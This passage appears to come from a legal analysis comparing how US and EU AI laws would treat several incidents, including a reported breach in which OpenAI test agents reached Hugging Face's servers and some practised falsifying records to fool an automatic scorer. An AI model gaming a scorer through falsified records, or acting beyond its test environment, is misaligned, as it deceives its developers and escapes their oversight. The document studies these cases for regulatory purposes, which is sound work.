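| RAISE Act, as amended | No. There is no frontier model. | Normally no. Driving software is not a general-purpose model. | Probably not. The injury and damage thresholds are not met, and the deception clause is arguable. |
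| AI Act: serious incident | No. There is no AI system. | The death meets the definition, but vehicle law governs the reporting. | Unclear. The harm to property may not be serious enough. |
| EU code of practice: systemic risk | No. There is no general-purpose model. | Normally no. Driving software is not a general-purpose model. | Yes. Cyber offence is a listed risk, and loss of control is relevant. |
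| Product Liability Directive | Yes, if a court finds the door defective. | Yes, if a court finds the car or its software defective. | No. The victim is a company. |

Only the text that does not require AI covers the door. If a trained model controlled the doors and failed to detect a crash, the AI Incident Database and the OECD would include the death. The two American laws still would not cover it, because such a model would be far too small and specialised.

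The result for the driverless car assumes that the car was on sale or in service. Uber's car in Tempe was a prototype, and the liability directive exempts a manufacturer that shows it had not put the product on the market or into service. A victim's family might then have to sue for negligence, which requires proof that the company was careless.

The Hugging Face breach is the hardest case under SB 53. Some agents practised falsifying their records, but their stated aim was to fool an automatic scorer. A regulator could argue that fooling the scorer deceived the developer, because OpenAI ran the tests. OpenAI could reply that a scorer is neither a control nor a monitor. The exception for evaluations might not protect OpenAI, since it designed the test to measure hacking and not deception. The regulator would still have to show that the behaviour demonstrated a materially increased risk of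 catastrophe.

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development of a model before the model goes on the market. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. The Act might therefore apply to one agent but not to another that did the same thing on the same day. The exemption is sensible for a model that stays in the laboratory, but these agents had reached another company's servers.

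None of these texts would clearly have required a public report in May 2026, when OpenAI's staff first noticed agents on the internet. Nobody outside the company was yet known to have been harmed, and the agents had not obviously deceived anyone. One provision of SB 53 does cover risks at that stage. It requires large developers to regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The state learns of a risk this way only if the company has recognised and assessed it.
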